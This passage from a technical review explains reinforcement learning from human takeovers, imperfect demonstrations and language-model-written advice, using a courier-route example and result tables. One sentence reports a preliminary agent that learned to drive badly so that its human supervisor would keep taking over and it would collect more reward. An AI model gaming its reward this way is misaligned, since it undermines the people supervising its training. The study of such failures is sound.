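The maximum at the junction selects the +1, so the −1 does not spread to earlier states. PVP teaches the program not to take the bridge, but it doesn't lower the value of reaching the junction.

When these values are stored in a table, the highest value in a state is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps to the nearest action that a person has demonstrated. The values therefore reflect closeness to demonstrated actions and do not predict points, travel time or crashes. A road that never leads to a demonstrated action has a value of 0, however quick it is. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which puts demonstrated actions along the whole route.

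Leaving out the reward also determines which errors PVP makes. If the courier avoids the bridge because she wrongly believes that it is closed, the program will copy her, since it has no reward to correct her labels. But it also won't override her to get a higher reward when she avoids the bridge because of the school.

### Why the labels are not rewards

Ordinary Q-learning can use a reward of +1 for each human action, but not a reward of −1 for each rejected one. A TD update needs the next state, and nobody knows where the rejected action would have led because the person prevented it. Peng and colleagues tried using only the +1 rewards in a preliminary experiment, and the agent learned nothing useful. It could collect the most reward by driving badly, so that the person would always take over.

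PVP avoids this by attaching the +1 to an action the agent can take for itself. The labels also limit the size of the values. Multiplying out the two squares gives

Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2[ Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) ]

The last term pushes the two values apart, much as CQL's penalty does, but the squared terms stop the push once the values reach +1 and −1. When Peng and colleagues replaced PVP's objective with CQL's, the values became much larger and the success rate on one driving task fell from 73% to 27%.

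### Results with human drivers

The main tests used three driving simulators (MetaDrive, CARLA and a modified Grand Theft Auto V), plus a small grid world with doors. Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences, who used a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. The table gives the MetaDrive results for keyboard control. Training and testing used different road layouts.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | All training steps | Crashes in training | Test success | Crashes per test episode |
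| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| PVP without TD loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% | 1.28 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% | 1.46 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. IWR imitates people and gives takeovers extra weight. HACO is an earlier takeover method that also learns values but does not bound them. TD3 is an actor-critic method that, like SAC, learns from the reward alone.

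PVP needed far fewer steps than the reward-based methods and caused far fewer crashes in training. But its trained agent crashed more often than theirs, and more than twice as often as the human driver, who averaged 0.39 crashes per episode. Most of the takeover methods had only one run because human time was limited. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

Removing the TD loss reduced the success rate from 86% to 22%, so the method depends on carrying the labels to other states. Adding the simulator's reward also lowered the success rate, to 76%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another likely reason is the difference in scale, because an episode earns about 350 points and the labels are only +1 and −1.

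In CARLA, PVP succeeded in 73% of tests after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for IWR. PVP used 6,600 human-controlled steps and IWR used 5,700, so PVP does not always need less human effort. In Grand Theft Auto V, 1,200 human-controlled steps were enough, and training took 16 minutes.

With a gamepad, PVP's success rate in MetaDrive was 92% and HACO's was zero. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limit, and a method that doesn't bound its values learns these extreme actions quickly. Supervisors also found the agent hard to correct when random variation made its actions jittery. A randomised version of PVP succeeded in only 20% of CARLA tests while using nearly twice as much human control.

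### An agent that asks for help

PVP needs a person to watch throughout training. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried to reduce that burden with an active version of DQfD. The agent requests the expert's action when it is unusually uncertain, then trains on that action with DQfD's margin loss.

One version measures uncertainty with ten sets of Q-value estimates. It converts each set into softmax probabilities and calculates how much they disagree. If one set rates two actions at (1, 0) and another rates them at (0, 1), the disagreement is about 0.11. If the ratings are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), it is only about 0.001. The two sets prefer different actions in both cases, but in the second case the choice hardly matters, so the agent has little reason to ask for help. The other version adds learned noise to the network's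 last layer and measures uncertainty by the resulting variance in the highest Q-value.

No single uncertainty threshold suits every task or stage of training, so the agent compares its current uncertainty with that of its recent steps. It requests expert actions when the current state ranks high enough, for example in the top 10% or 30%. Each request brings up to five consecutive expert actions, until the agent has used up its budget.

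Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simple control tasks, running each 20 times. In Lunar Lander, the noise-based version needed a median of 47,500 steps to solve the task, compared with 402,500 for DQfD with the same number of expert actions. An agent that requested expert actions at random needed 160,000. The version with ten sets of estimates was only slightly faster than its random-request counterpart (205,000 steps against 217,500). In Mountain Car, the noise-based version was slower than random requests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from receiving labels during training, in states the agent reaches.

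An expert that took random actions 40% of the time hurt both DQfD and the active method. When the expert was weak but consistent, DQfD still did poorly, but the active agent learned nearly as well as with a perfect expert.

An agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain will drive over the bridge without asking if it is confident in a value estimate that is too high. Peng and colleagues also object that, in a real car, letting the agent decide when to involve the person would expose that person to its unpredictable mistakes.

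### When people really take over

PVP's labels are correct if people take over at the moment of a mistake and then act well. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a strong reference agent on each task with RLPD and judged the actions by its value estimates.

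The quality of the robot's current action hardly predicted takeovers, because it was nearly the same whether or not people took over. People reacted instead to a lack of progress over several steps. In the researchers' fitted model, a takeover becomes more likely if the state's value has dropped by at least 0.158 over the last nine steps. On held-out data, this model predicted 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a model based on the current action, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted occurred.

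The corrections were also poor by the reference agent's estimates. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from the goal. The human action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. If those estimates are right, PVP's labels would have ranked the two actions wrongly in about a third to a half of cases.

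The estimates may underrate the participants, because the tasks had several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and the reference agent used only one. But a person who favours another solution still gives the agent being trained confusing labels.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

A late takeover puts PVP's labels on the wrong actions. Suppose the program's mistake is turning towards the bridge at the crossroads. The van then drives along the approach road and joins a queue before the courier takes over and reverses out. "Reverse" gets +1 and "wait" gets −1, although waiting wasn't the mistake. TD learning then carries the +1 back to the approach road, where the value becomes 0.9, and to the crossroads, where the mistaken turn gets 0.81. The program therefore learns to value the mistaken turn as well as how to escape from the queue.

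Inconsistent takeovers have a milder effect if the inconsistency is random, because random errors partly average out, while an error the courier repeats on every trip does not. If the same action gets +1 in a fraction f of its labels and −1 in the rest, its value settles at 2f − 1, ignoring the TD loss. If the courier corrects the bridge to the ring road 60% of the time and the ring road to the bridge 40% of the time, the ring road's value settles at 0.2 and the bridge's at −0.2. The ring road still has the higher value, but the gap is 0.4 instead of 2.

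She may also fail to take over when she should. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on how often the shared driving violates the person's intentions during training. The discounted number of violations is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the rate of bad agent actions that the person lets pass, ε is the rate of bad actions by the person, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. If κ and ε are both 5%, ψ is 37%, and γ is 0.99, missed takeovers contribute 5 violations to the bound and bad human driving contributes 1.85. The bound does not cover the finished agent driving without human correction.

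### Q-OIL: a bonus that doesn't spread

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that takeovers work better as suggestions of what to try than as correct answers. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) learns from the task reward and adds a small bonus b to each transition under human control. The bonus makes the agent more likely to try what the person did, and the agent then learns from the task reward whether it worked.

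With a single critic, the bonus would travel backwards like any other reward and raise the values of the actions that made the takeover necessary. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic ignores the bonus, and its target is

r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

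The agent's policy follows the optimistic critic. A weak cloning term also pulls it towards the human actions.

Suppose the ring road's task value is 0.5, the bonus is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. After a takeover at the junction, the optimistic critic values the ring road at 0.6. The drive to the junction, which the program made by itself, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whereas with one critic it would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, the agent reached the goal with two critics but got stuck with one, which spread the bonus to every visited state.

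Q-OIL's standard bonus is 0.025. In tabular Q-learning, this bonus can make the agent prefer the person's action only if the alternative is less than 0.025 better, so the agent would still choose a bridge worth 0.2 more than the ring road. PVP's labels have no such limit. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that the bonus fades out by itself as takeovers become rare in the replay buffer. Its average effect does fade, but an action that only the person ever takes in some state keeps its full bonus there.

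Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and Q-OIL learned best. On three tasks with a real robot arm, all supervised by one person, its success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also beat the baselines in simulations with an artificial supervisor. The baselines listed for those simulations included PVP, which the four participants did not test.

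The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They compared it with the same method without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the comparison method never succeeded. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, and the comparison method did so in 3. Q-OIL also required less human control, at 18% of steps against 25% on the backpack task and 11% against 24% on the pouring task.

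The quality of the corrections still matters. With a perfect artificial supervisor, most methods did well and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

### ReF-HIL: a floor and a fence

Q-OIL makes human actions slightly more attractive but does not use information about which ones led to success. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human driving to estimate values directly. It first trains a separate critic on successful demonstrations, takeovers that the person continued until the task was done, and failures that the person marked as unrecoverable. This critic provides a reference action a_ref for each state and an estimate I(s) of that action's value.

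The main critic then splits each Q-value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + A(s, a) − A(s, a_ref)

The last two terms cancel for the reference action, so B(s) is that action's value. For any action a, those two terms together are its advantage over the reference action. ReF-HIL keeps a separate value for each of several time horizons, and these formulas show the value for one horizon.

Three rules shape the values:

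- **Floor.** In states from successful human experience, a loss raises B(s) if it is below I(s). If B(s) is already higher, the loss has no effect, so the agent can learn that even the reference action is worth more than the human results suggested.
- **Ranking.** For up to ten agent actions before a takeover, a loss pushes the action's value below the reference action's by a margin c, equal to the cost of one step.
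- **Fence.** A second network learns which actions people tend to take in each state. For actions outside this region, ReF-HIL replaces the learned value with B(s) − c − ‖a − a_ref‖², so they can never outrank the reference action.

Within the allowed distance of the human's actions, the policy follows the values and isn't penalized for differing from the person. ReF-HIL therefore doesn't assume that human actions are optimal, but it does assume that a good action lies close to one of them. It can learn to steer along the ring road more smoothly than the courier did, but if she has never taken the bridge, it can't switch to that route because doing so would take it too far from her actions.

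The ranking rule partly accounts for late takeovers by penalizing the last ten actions before the person steps in. The robot receives ten commands a second, so the rule misses any mistake made more than a second before the takeover. It also penalizes any harmless actions within that second.

Luo and colleagues tested ReF-HIL on a real robot arm, starting with 20 demonstrations per task. They compared it with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL (which puts human corrections in an RLPD-style replay buffer) and SiLRI (which adjusts how closely the agent must imitate each correction). The table lists success without human help:

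| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Mount a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90% success. These results come from 60 attempts by each final policy, so they don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run. HIL-SERL had achieved high success rates in earlier work, so its low scores here partly reflect the short training time.

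The floor and ranking rules contributed more than the fence. Removing them cut success on cable routing from 95% to 46.7%, while removing the fence cut it to 76.7%. After about five minutes of training, the full method's value estimates along one successful cable-routing attempt were off by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.648 without the floor and ranking rules. Without them, the critic estimated the value of the final steps reasonably well but badly underestimated the earlier ones.

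On the gear task, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the average episode length. Luo and colleagues suggest that a fence can hold the agent back where the task needs only small adjustments, especially if the person's corrections are inconsistent.

They also tested whether a permanent imitation penalty inside the fence would do harm. On cable routing, the agent reached 45% success after about 70 minutes with the penalty and 90% without it. The reference policy, which learned only from human data, reached 65%. Each version had only one training run, but the result agrees with the effect of a permanent margin loss.

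### What interaction makes possible

PVP, Q-OIL and ReF-HIL show that labels from states the agent itself reaches can be useful. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that some learners need such labels. In its setting, the learner never sees rewards and tries to match the expert's return, and it can ask for the expert's action in any state its own policy reaches.

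Their algorithm, OVI, starts from a list of candidate value functions. It assumes only that the expert's true value function is on the list, and it doesn't know which one that is. Its reasoning rests on an exact formula for how much less the learner earns than the expert:

shortfall = Σ E[ Q_E(s, a_E) − Q_E(s, a) ]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the states s are those the learner visits. Q_E is the expert's value function, a_E is the action the expert would take and a is the learner's action. OVI looks for the candidate value function under which the value of the expert's actions exceeds that of the learner's by the most, then raises the probability of the actions that have high values under that candidate. It repeats this until no candidate gives a significant gap between the expert and the learner. The true value function is one of the candidates, so the learner's real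 shortfall must then be small too.

The number of labels OVI needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and does not depend on the number of states. It also grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted shortfall, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

Cloning and DAgger instead need a learner that can represent the expert's policy, which can be much harder. Suppose a town has 20 junctions, each with two equally good roads. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, optimal ways to drive, and a cloned program has to reproduce the courier's arbitrary choice at every junction. They all share one value function, and a program that has learned this function can take either road.

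That freedom is dangerous without interaction. Suppose two streets leave the depot, both worth 1 if the courier drives on from there, and she always takes the left one. A program that follows her values will treat the streets as equal and take the right one half the time. That street leads to a junction where she has never driven, and where one turn is worth 1 and the other 0. Her recorded trips can't show which turn is right, however many there are, so the program chooses wrongly half the time it gets there and loses a quarter of the reward on average. Viano and colleagues prove that any offline learner that derives its policy from the candidate values in this way cannot avoid a loss of at least a quarter, even with unlimited data. A single label at the unfamiliar junction would show the program which turn to take.

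A clone would have kept to the left street and avoided the trap. But Viano and colleagues show that in larger problems, every offline method, including cloning, can need demonstrations in proportion to the number of states, even if the list has only two candidates. Offline value learning can still work if the expert's trips cover enough of the states the learner might reach.

The experiments used progressively smaller learner networks on four simple control tasks to test whether values really are easier to represent. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each method had 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of labels, and was run 50 times. At full size, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the networks shrank, as did SPOIL, an offline value-based method. OVI was the best method across the range and still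 did well with only 2 units per layer. The version of OVI tested was a simplified one that the proof doesn't cover, with one policy for all time steps.

If the expert is optimal, OVI can use even cruder values, giving the top value to every action the expert ever takes and zero to the rest. This can fail with a suboptimal expert. Suppose the courier takes the ring road, worth 1, on 90% of trips and the lane, worth 0, on the other 10%, for an average of 0.9. The crude values rate both roads equally because she uses both, so they give OVI no signal to change its starting policy of choosing at random, which averages 0.5. If the list includes the true values of 1 and 0, the 0.4 gap between her average and the program's moves the program towards the ring road.

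OVI's guarantee also doesn't directly apply to takeovers. In OVI, the expert labels a random sample of the states the learner visits, including those where the learner is doing well. A courier who decides when to take over will mostly label states where progress has stalled. If the program took a slightly worse road at an earlier junction and she let it pass, it receives no label there.

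## Starting values instead of action labels: flawed advice from a language model

Takeovers need a person at the controls for at least part of training. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, replaced the person with a short program written by a large language model. Such a program can produce demonstrations at almost no cost, but it often makes mistakes. They tried two ways of learning from it. Action pretraining fits Q-values to the actions the program took. Value warmstart ignores which action the program took and gives every action in a state the same starting value, based on the usual outcome from that state.

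### A program as the expert

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In UnlockPickup, the agent must find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. It sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid in front of it and gets no reward until it picks up the box. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), according to the Farama Foundation's *Unlock Pickup* page, so a return of about 0.9 is close to the maximum.

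Kadkol and Wong gave the language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a description of each task and the documentation for RLang, a language for writing rules that a learning agent can use. The model wrote rules such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up". The researchers watched the resulting program play and described its failures to the model, which then revised the rules. The simplest task needed no revisions and the hardest about six. Some programs still walked in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

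In action pretraining, the program plays and the researchers keep only its successful episodes. A DQN agent then trains on these with 1-step and 10-step TD losses, as in DQfD's pretraining but without the margin loss. Value warmstart has four steps:

1. The program plays 200 episodes, and a network learns to imitate it using only the agent's limited view. Failed episodes count too.
2. This clone plays another 200 episodes.
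3. A value network V learns to predict the discounted reward that the clone went on to collect from each observation.
4. The DQN agent starts with the value network's weights, arranged so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a and observation o.

With either method, the agent keeps consulting the program once it starts to play. At first it takes its own greedy action half the time, a random action a quarter of the time and the program's action a quarter of the time. The shares of random actions and program actions gradually fall to 2.5% each.

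### Why equal starting values can help

Suppose the ring road is worth 1.0, the bridge 1.2, and the lane 0.5, and the courier always takes the ring road. If only her action gets a starting value, the ring road starts at 1.0 and the other roads at 0. With a step size of 0.1, the program then needs to try the bridge 18 times before its estimate exceeds the ring road's, and a mostly greedy program rarely tries it. Value warmstart starts all three roads at 1.0. One drive over the bridge raises its estimate to 1.02, and the program prefers it from then on.

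Equal values give the program no reason to choose one road over another, but they make wrong turns easy to detect. Suppose the crossroads before the junction has a starting value of 0.9, γ is 0.9, and driving earns no reward until the delivery. The TD target for driving to the junction is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, so that action keeps its value. A side street that leads to a state worth 0.6 has a target of 0.54, so its value falls the first time the program tries it, even if the program has never completed a delivery.

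Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that starting values of this kind have the same effect as a bonus for moving to better states. The bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state. Compare an agent that receives this bonus with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values all start higher by Φ(s). The second agent's TD error, written in terms of the first agent's Q-values, is

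r + γ [ Φ(s′) + max Q(s′, a′) ] − Φ(s) − Q(s, a)

which is also the first agent's error once we include its bonus. Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates. Φ raises every action in a state equally, so it never changes which action has the highest value. An earlier theorem shows that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the courier's habits can affect how fast the program learns but not which policy is best. Wiewiora's proof covers tables and is only a rough guide to Kadkol and Wong's network, where updating one state also changes others.

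The level of the starting values matters too. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid, using the optimal state values as Φ. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting every action at its state's optimal value plus a constant. With a constant of 0, the agent learned fast but took a long time to become steady, because untried actions tied with the best ones. A constant just below zero fixed this by letting the first good action rise above the rest. (The paper prints this constant as 0.01 but calls it pessimistic, which fits −0.01.) With constants of 1 and −1, the agents did not converge within 100,000 steps. Values that are too high make the agent try every action, perhaps several times, while values that are too low let even a poor action rise when the agent tries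 it, so the agent may keep repeating it.

Value warmstart tends to set starting values too low, because a policy cloned from flawed advice earns less reward on average than the best policy. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are below the optimum, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

### Damaging one skill at a time

To control how bad the advice was, Kadkol and Wong started with a program that had access to the whole grid and solved UnlockPickup optimally. They chose five of its eight sub-skills and replaced one or two at a time with random actions, which gave five programs with one damaged skill and ten with two. They trained five agents for each program.

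The table shows how value warmstart did with four of the five one-skill programs:

| Damaged skill | Return of the program alone | Return of the trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

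A program that acts at random next to the key soon picks it up by chance, so this damage has little effect. Wandering at random in search of the box hurts performance far more. Even in that case, the agent ended up performing much better than its advice, so it did more than copy it.

With two damaged skills, most agents reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. Agents did worst when the damaged skills were walking to the door and finding the box, with an average return that levelled off at about 0.6 and varied widely between runs. The return of a DQN agent without advice stayed near zero throughout.

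Most agents pretrained on actions from the same damaged programs started with high returns because they already reproduced the advice. Their returns then fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. When the program had one damaged skill, returns had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps. Returns under value warmstart began near zero, because its agents had no preferred action, and rose without collapsing.

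### What caused the collapse

Kadkol and Wong's explanation is that action pretraining teaches the agent the program's mistakes, and that online updates then erase the imitated behaviour before the agent has learned anything better. The second claim is more convincing than the first, because agents also collapsed, though they took longer, when the program's damage barely mattered and it scored 0.88 by itself. Wrong labels therefore can't be the whole cause. The pretrained values may have been fragile even where the policy was good, much as conservative values can suffer a drop when online learning begins.

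One source of fragility is that almost all of the agent's own transitions earn no reward. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Fill in the Blanks* that such data push a network's values towards zero and make it forget what it learned from demonstrations. Value warmstart may resist this better because its values are already consistent from one state to the next. If V(s) is close to γV(s′) along the clone's paths, a transition without a reward hardly changes the values.

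The training schedule probably also contributed. If the runs lasted 2 million steps, the program's share of the actions had reached its minimum by 0.4 million, just before the collapse. The replay buffer held 100,000 transitions, and the published algorithm doesn't protect the demonstrations from being overwritten, so they would also have been gone by then. But the schedule can't explain the collapse by itself, because value warmstart used the same schedule and many of its agents kept improving after the program's share had fallen.

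Another difference is that the damaged programs had access to the whole grid, so some of their actions depended on things hidden from the agent. Kadkol and Wong also tested action pretraining with three handwritten programs that used only the agent's view. On UnlockPickup, the worst of these led to a return of only about 0.1, but agents with the other two started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving, so action pretraining doesn't always collapse. Value warmstart avoids the mismatch between the program's view and the agent's by cloning the program into a network with the agent's view.

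This makes it hard to credit the equal starting values alone. The two methods also differ in whether they keep failed episodes, collect extra episodes with a clone, and learn from complete returns or TD targets. The comparison with an unaided agent is even less clear, because the program kept suggesting actions during play and Kadkol and Wong did not test those suggestions with an ordinary, randomly initialized network. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues found that random Q-values did about as well as pretrained ones when the agent started with a good policy, and something similar could be true here.

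Neither method includes a margin or softmax term, so the collapse is evidence about TD pretraining on demonstrated actions. DQfD's margin loss might have prevented the collapse, or it might have made the damaged skills harder to relearn.

### Giving demonstrated actions the value they earned

Basiri Azad and Boedecker still use action labels to set starting values, but they calculate each labeled action's value from the demonstration's return. Their tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An action that comes k steps before the final reward in a successful demonstration starts with a value of γᵏ. When the values are stored in a table, all other actions start at 0, and ordinary Q-learning then updates the values.

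If the outcome of every action is certain, γᵏ can't be higher than the action's optimal value, because the best policy could take the same action and then repeat the rest of the demonstration. If the courier takes 10 steps where 6 would be enough and γ = 0.9, her route gives a starting value of 0.35, while the optimal value is 0.53. TD updates can later raise the estimate, so a poor demonstration need not limit the final policy.

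The argument fails when success depends on luck. If a street gets the van there only half the time, one successful trip gives that street a value of 1 when its true value is 0.5. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) derives lower bounds from expected returns and discusses the bias from using sampled returns instead. Keeping only successful demonstrations makes that bias worse, because no failed trips bring the average down.

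Basiri Azad and Boedecker illustrate the benefit with a 3 × 3 grid that has four actions in every state. They define regret as the probability of taking a suboptimal action, averaged over the nine states. Without demonstrations, all values are zero and the agent chooses at random, so its regret is 3/4 = 0.75. One optimal demonstration passes through five of the states. There the agent acts at random only 10% of the time, and a random action is wrong three times out of four, so it makes a mistake with probability 0.075. The average is

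(5 × 0.075 + 4 × 0.75) / 9 = 0.375

which is half as much.

The calculation assumes a perfect demonstrator. If she had chosen the wrong action in two of her five states, the agent would be wrong in those two with probability 0.975, and its average error probability would be 0.575. With three mistakes the average would be 0.675, still better than choosing at random, and with four it would be 0.775. These figures describe the agent before it has learned from its own experience. They also count every mistake equally, whether it adds one step or makes the agent fail the task.

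An average over all states can understate the benefit, because an agent that follows the demonstration spends more time in the states the demonstration covers. On three versions of FrozenLake, a maze with holes in the ice, Basiri Azad and Boedecker initialised the values from one demonstration and measured regret only in the states the agent visited. Regret was 0.59, 0.26 and 0.38, compared with about 0.75 without the demonstration.

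For continuous tasks they use a neural network, in a method called SODA. It continues to train on the demonstrations during play, with their total returns in place of single-step rewards, so the demonstrations do more than set the starting values. SODA also predicts which of several value ranges an action falls into, which keeps its estimates within known limits. The discount factor has to be high enough for the signal to reach the first states. In a 100-step task, the first action starts at 0.37 if γ is 0.99 but at only 0.006 if γ is 0.95. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.00002, which is a mistake.)

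The SODA experiments used LunarLander and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with three runs each. With rewards only for success, TD3 failed on both tasks. SODA learned both from ten demonstrations, and one was also enough. Filling half of each batch with demonstrations, as RLPD does, helped little. Demonstrations from a half-trained agent, which completed the tasks inefficiently, slowed learning on HalfCheetah and slightly affected the final result on LunarLander. Two fairly simple tasks do not show how far SODA's tolerance for flawed demonstrations extends.

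An earlier method, from *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues, 2022), explicitly treats the return as a lower bound. Its target for each transition is the larger of the usual TD target and the return that the recorded episode went on to collect. Early in training the return is usually larger, so the reward affects the whole demonstrated path at once. Once the agent finds something better, the TD target becomes the larger of the two. On five simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each, the change sped up both soft actor-critic and TD3. Without it, neither algorithm made any progress on two of the tasks, although the same demonstrations were in their replay buffers. The final policies matched or beat the demonstrations, including some deliberately slow ones.

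Taking the larger number also makes the estimates too high. Suppose a road earns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and its TD target has settled at the correct value of 1.0. The target becomes 1.0 when the road earns 0.5 and 1.5 when it earns 1.5, so it averages 1.25. Wilcox and colleagues report that where rewards are frequent and informative, their method doesn't help and can slow learning by overestimating Q-values.

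### Rating states instead of choosing actions

Value warmstart infers what a state is worth from what happened afterwards. An expert could also be asked directly. In *Expert Q-learning* (Meng, Yazidi and colleagues, 2021), the expert rates each state as bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (1) and does not recommend any action. A separate network E learns to predict these ratings, and the method calculates each Q-value as

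Q(s, a) = E(s) + Q_raw(s, a) − (average of Q_raw over all actions)

where Q_raw is the output of the ordinary Q-network. If E is 1 and the raw outputs for the ring road, bridge and lane are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5, their average is 1.8 and the final values are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7. If all three raw outputs were 10 higher, the final values would be the same. The ratings therefore influence the level of the values, and the Q-network alone determines the order of the actions. Unlike a starting value, the ratings keep affecting the agent throughout training.

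The formula makes the average action value equal the rating, which can be badly wrong. In a board position with one winning move and nine losing ones, a good player would rate the position 1, although the average move is worth −0.8. Raising that average to 1 would put the winning move at 2.8.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on the board game Othello, against three opponents. The "expert" was a table of weights for the squares on the board, which they used to rate 10,000 positions. The scores below are averages of ten runs, where 1 means winning every game and a draw counts as half a win:

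| Opponent | Double duelling Q-learning | Expert Q-learning without ratings | Expert Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random moves | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Greedy, one move ahead | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 70% random, 30% guided by the table | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Against the random opponent, nearly all of the improvement came from the separate network. The ratings added 0.12 against the other two opponents. The third opponent chose some of its moves with the same table that produced the ratings, which may have made the ratings unusually informative. But the agents trained against that opponent also played each other, and the one with ratings won 79% of its 4,720 games against the one without.

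Meng and colleagues also found much smaller Q-values than in ordinary double duelling Q-learning, which they interpret as less overestimation. But small values aren't necessarily accurate. In their description of the training, the reward for every move is the discounted final result. If a player wins after 30 of its own moves, the true value at the start of the game would then be about 22, far above any rating. The scores are therefore better evidence for the method than its small Q-values.

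### What the missing labels cost

The clearest drawback of leaving out action labels is poor early performance. Value warmstart started with near-zero performance in the runs where action pretraining started high.

The agent also has to rediscover choices that the expert could have shown it. If the courier is right at ten junctions with three roads each, the program can learn all ten choices from her labels. With equal starting values instead, it has a 1 in 59,049 chance of guessing the whole route first time. If its state values are accurate and the streets are predictable, it can rule out each wrong road after one try, so it makes at most 20 wrong turns. Trying each action is practical with three roads per junction, but infeasible in a building task with a million possible actions unless the network can generalise from one action to many others.

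Kadkol and Wong reduced this drawback by letting the program suggest actions during play. Their agents therefore received action advice, but as suggestions to try rather than as a preference built into the Q-values. Q-OIL uses takeovers in a similar way.

A value start also discards information about which actions the expert avoided. If the courier avoids the bridge because of the school, her choice only sets a starting value of 1.0 for every road at the junction, including the bridge. One drive past the school raises the bridge's value to 1.02, and the program keeps using it. State ratings could record her objection if she rated the street outside the school as bad, and they would apply from whichever direction the van approached. But her driving log contains no such ratings, so someone would have to ask her for them. She might also rate the bridge as bad if she wrongly believed it was closed.
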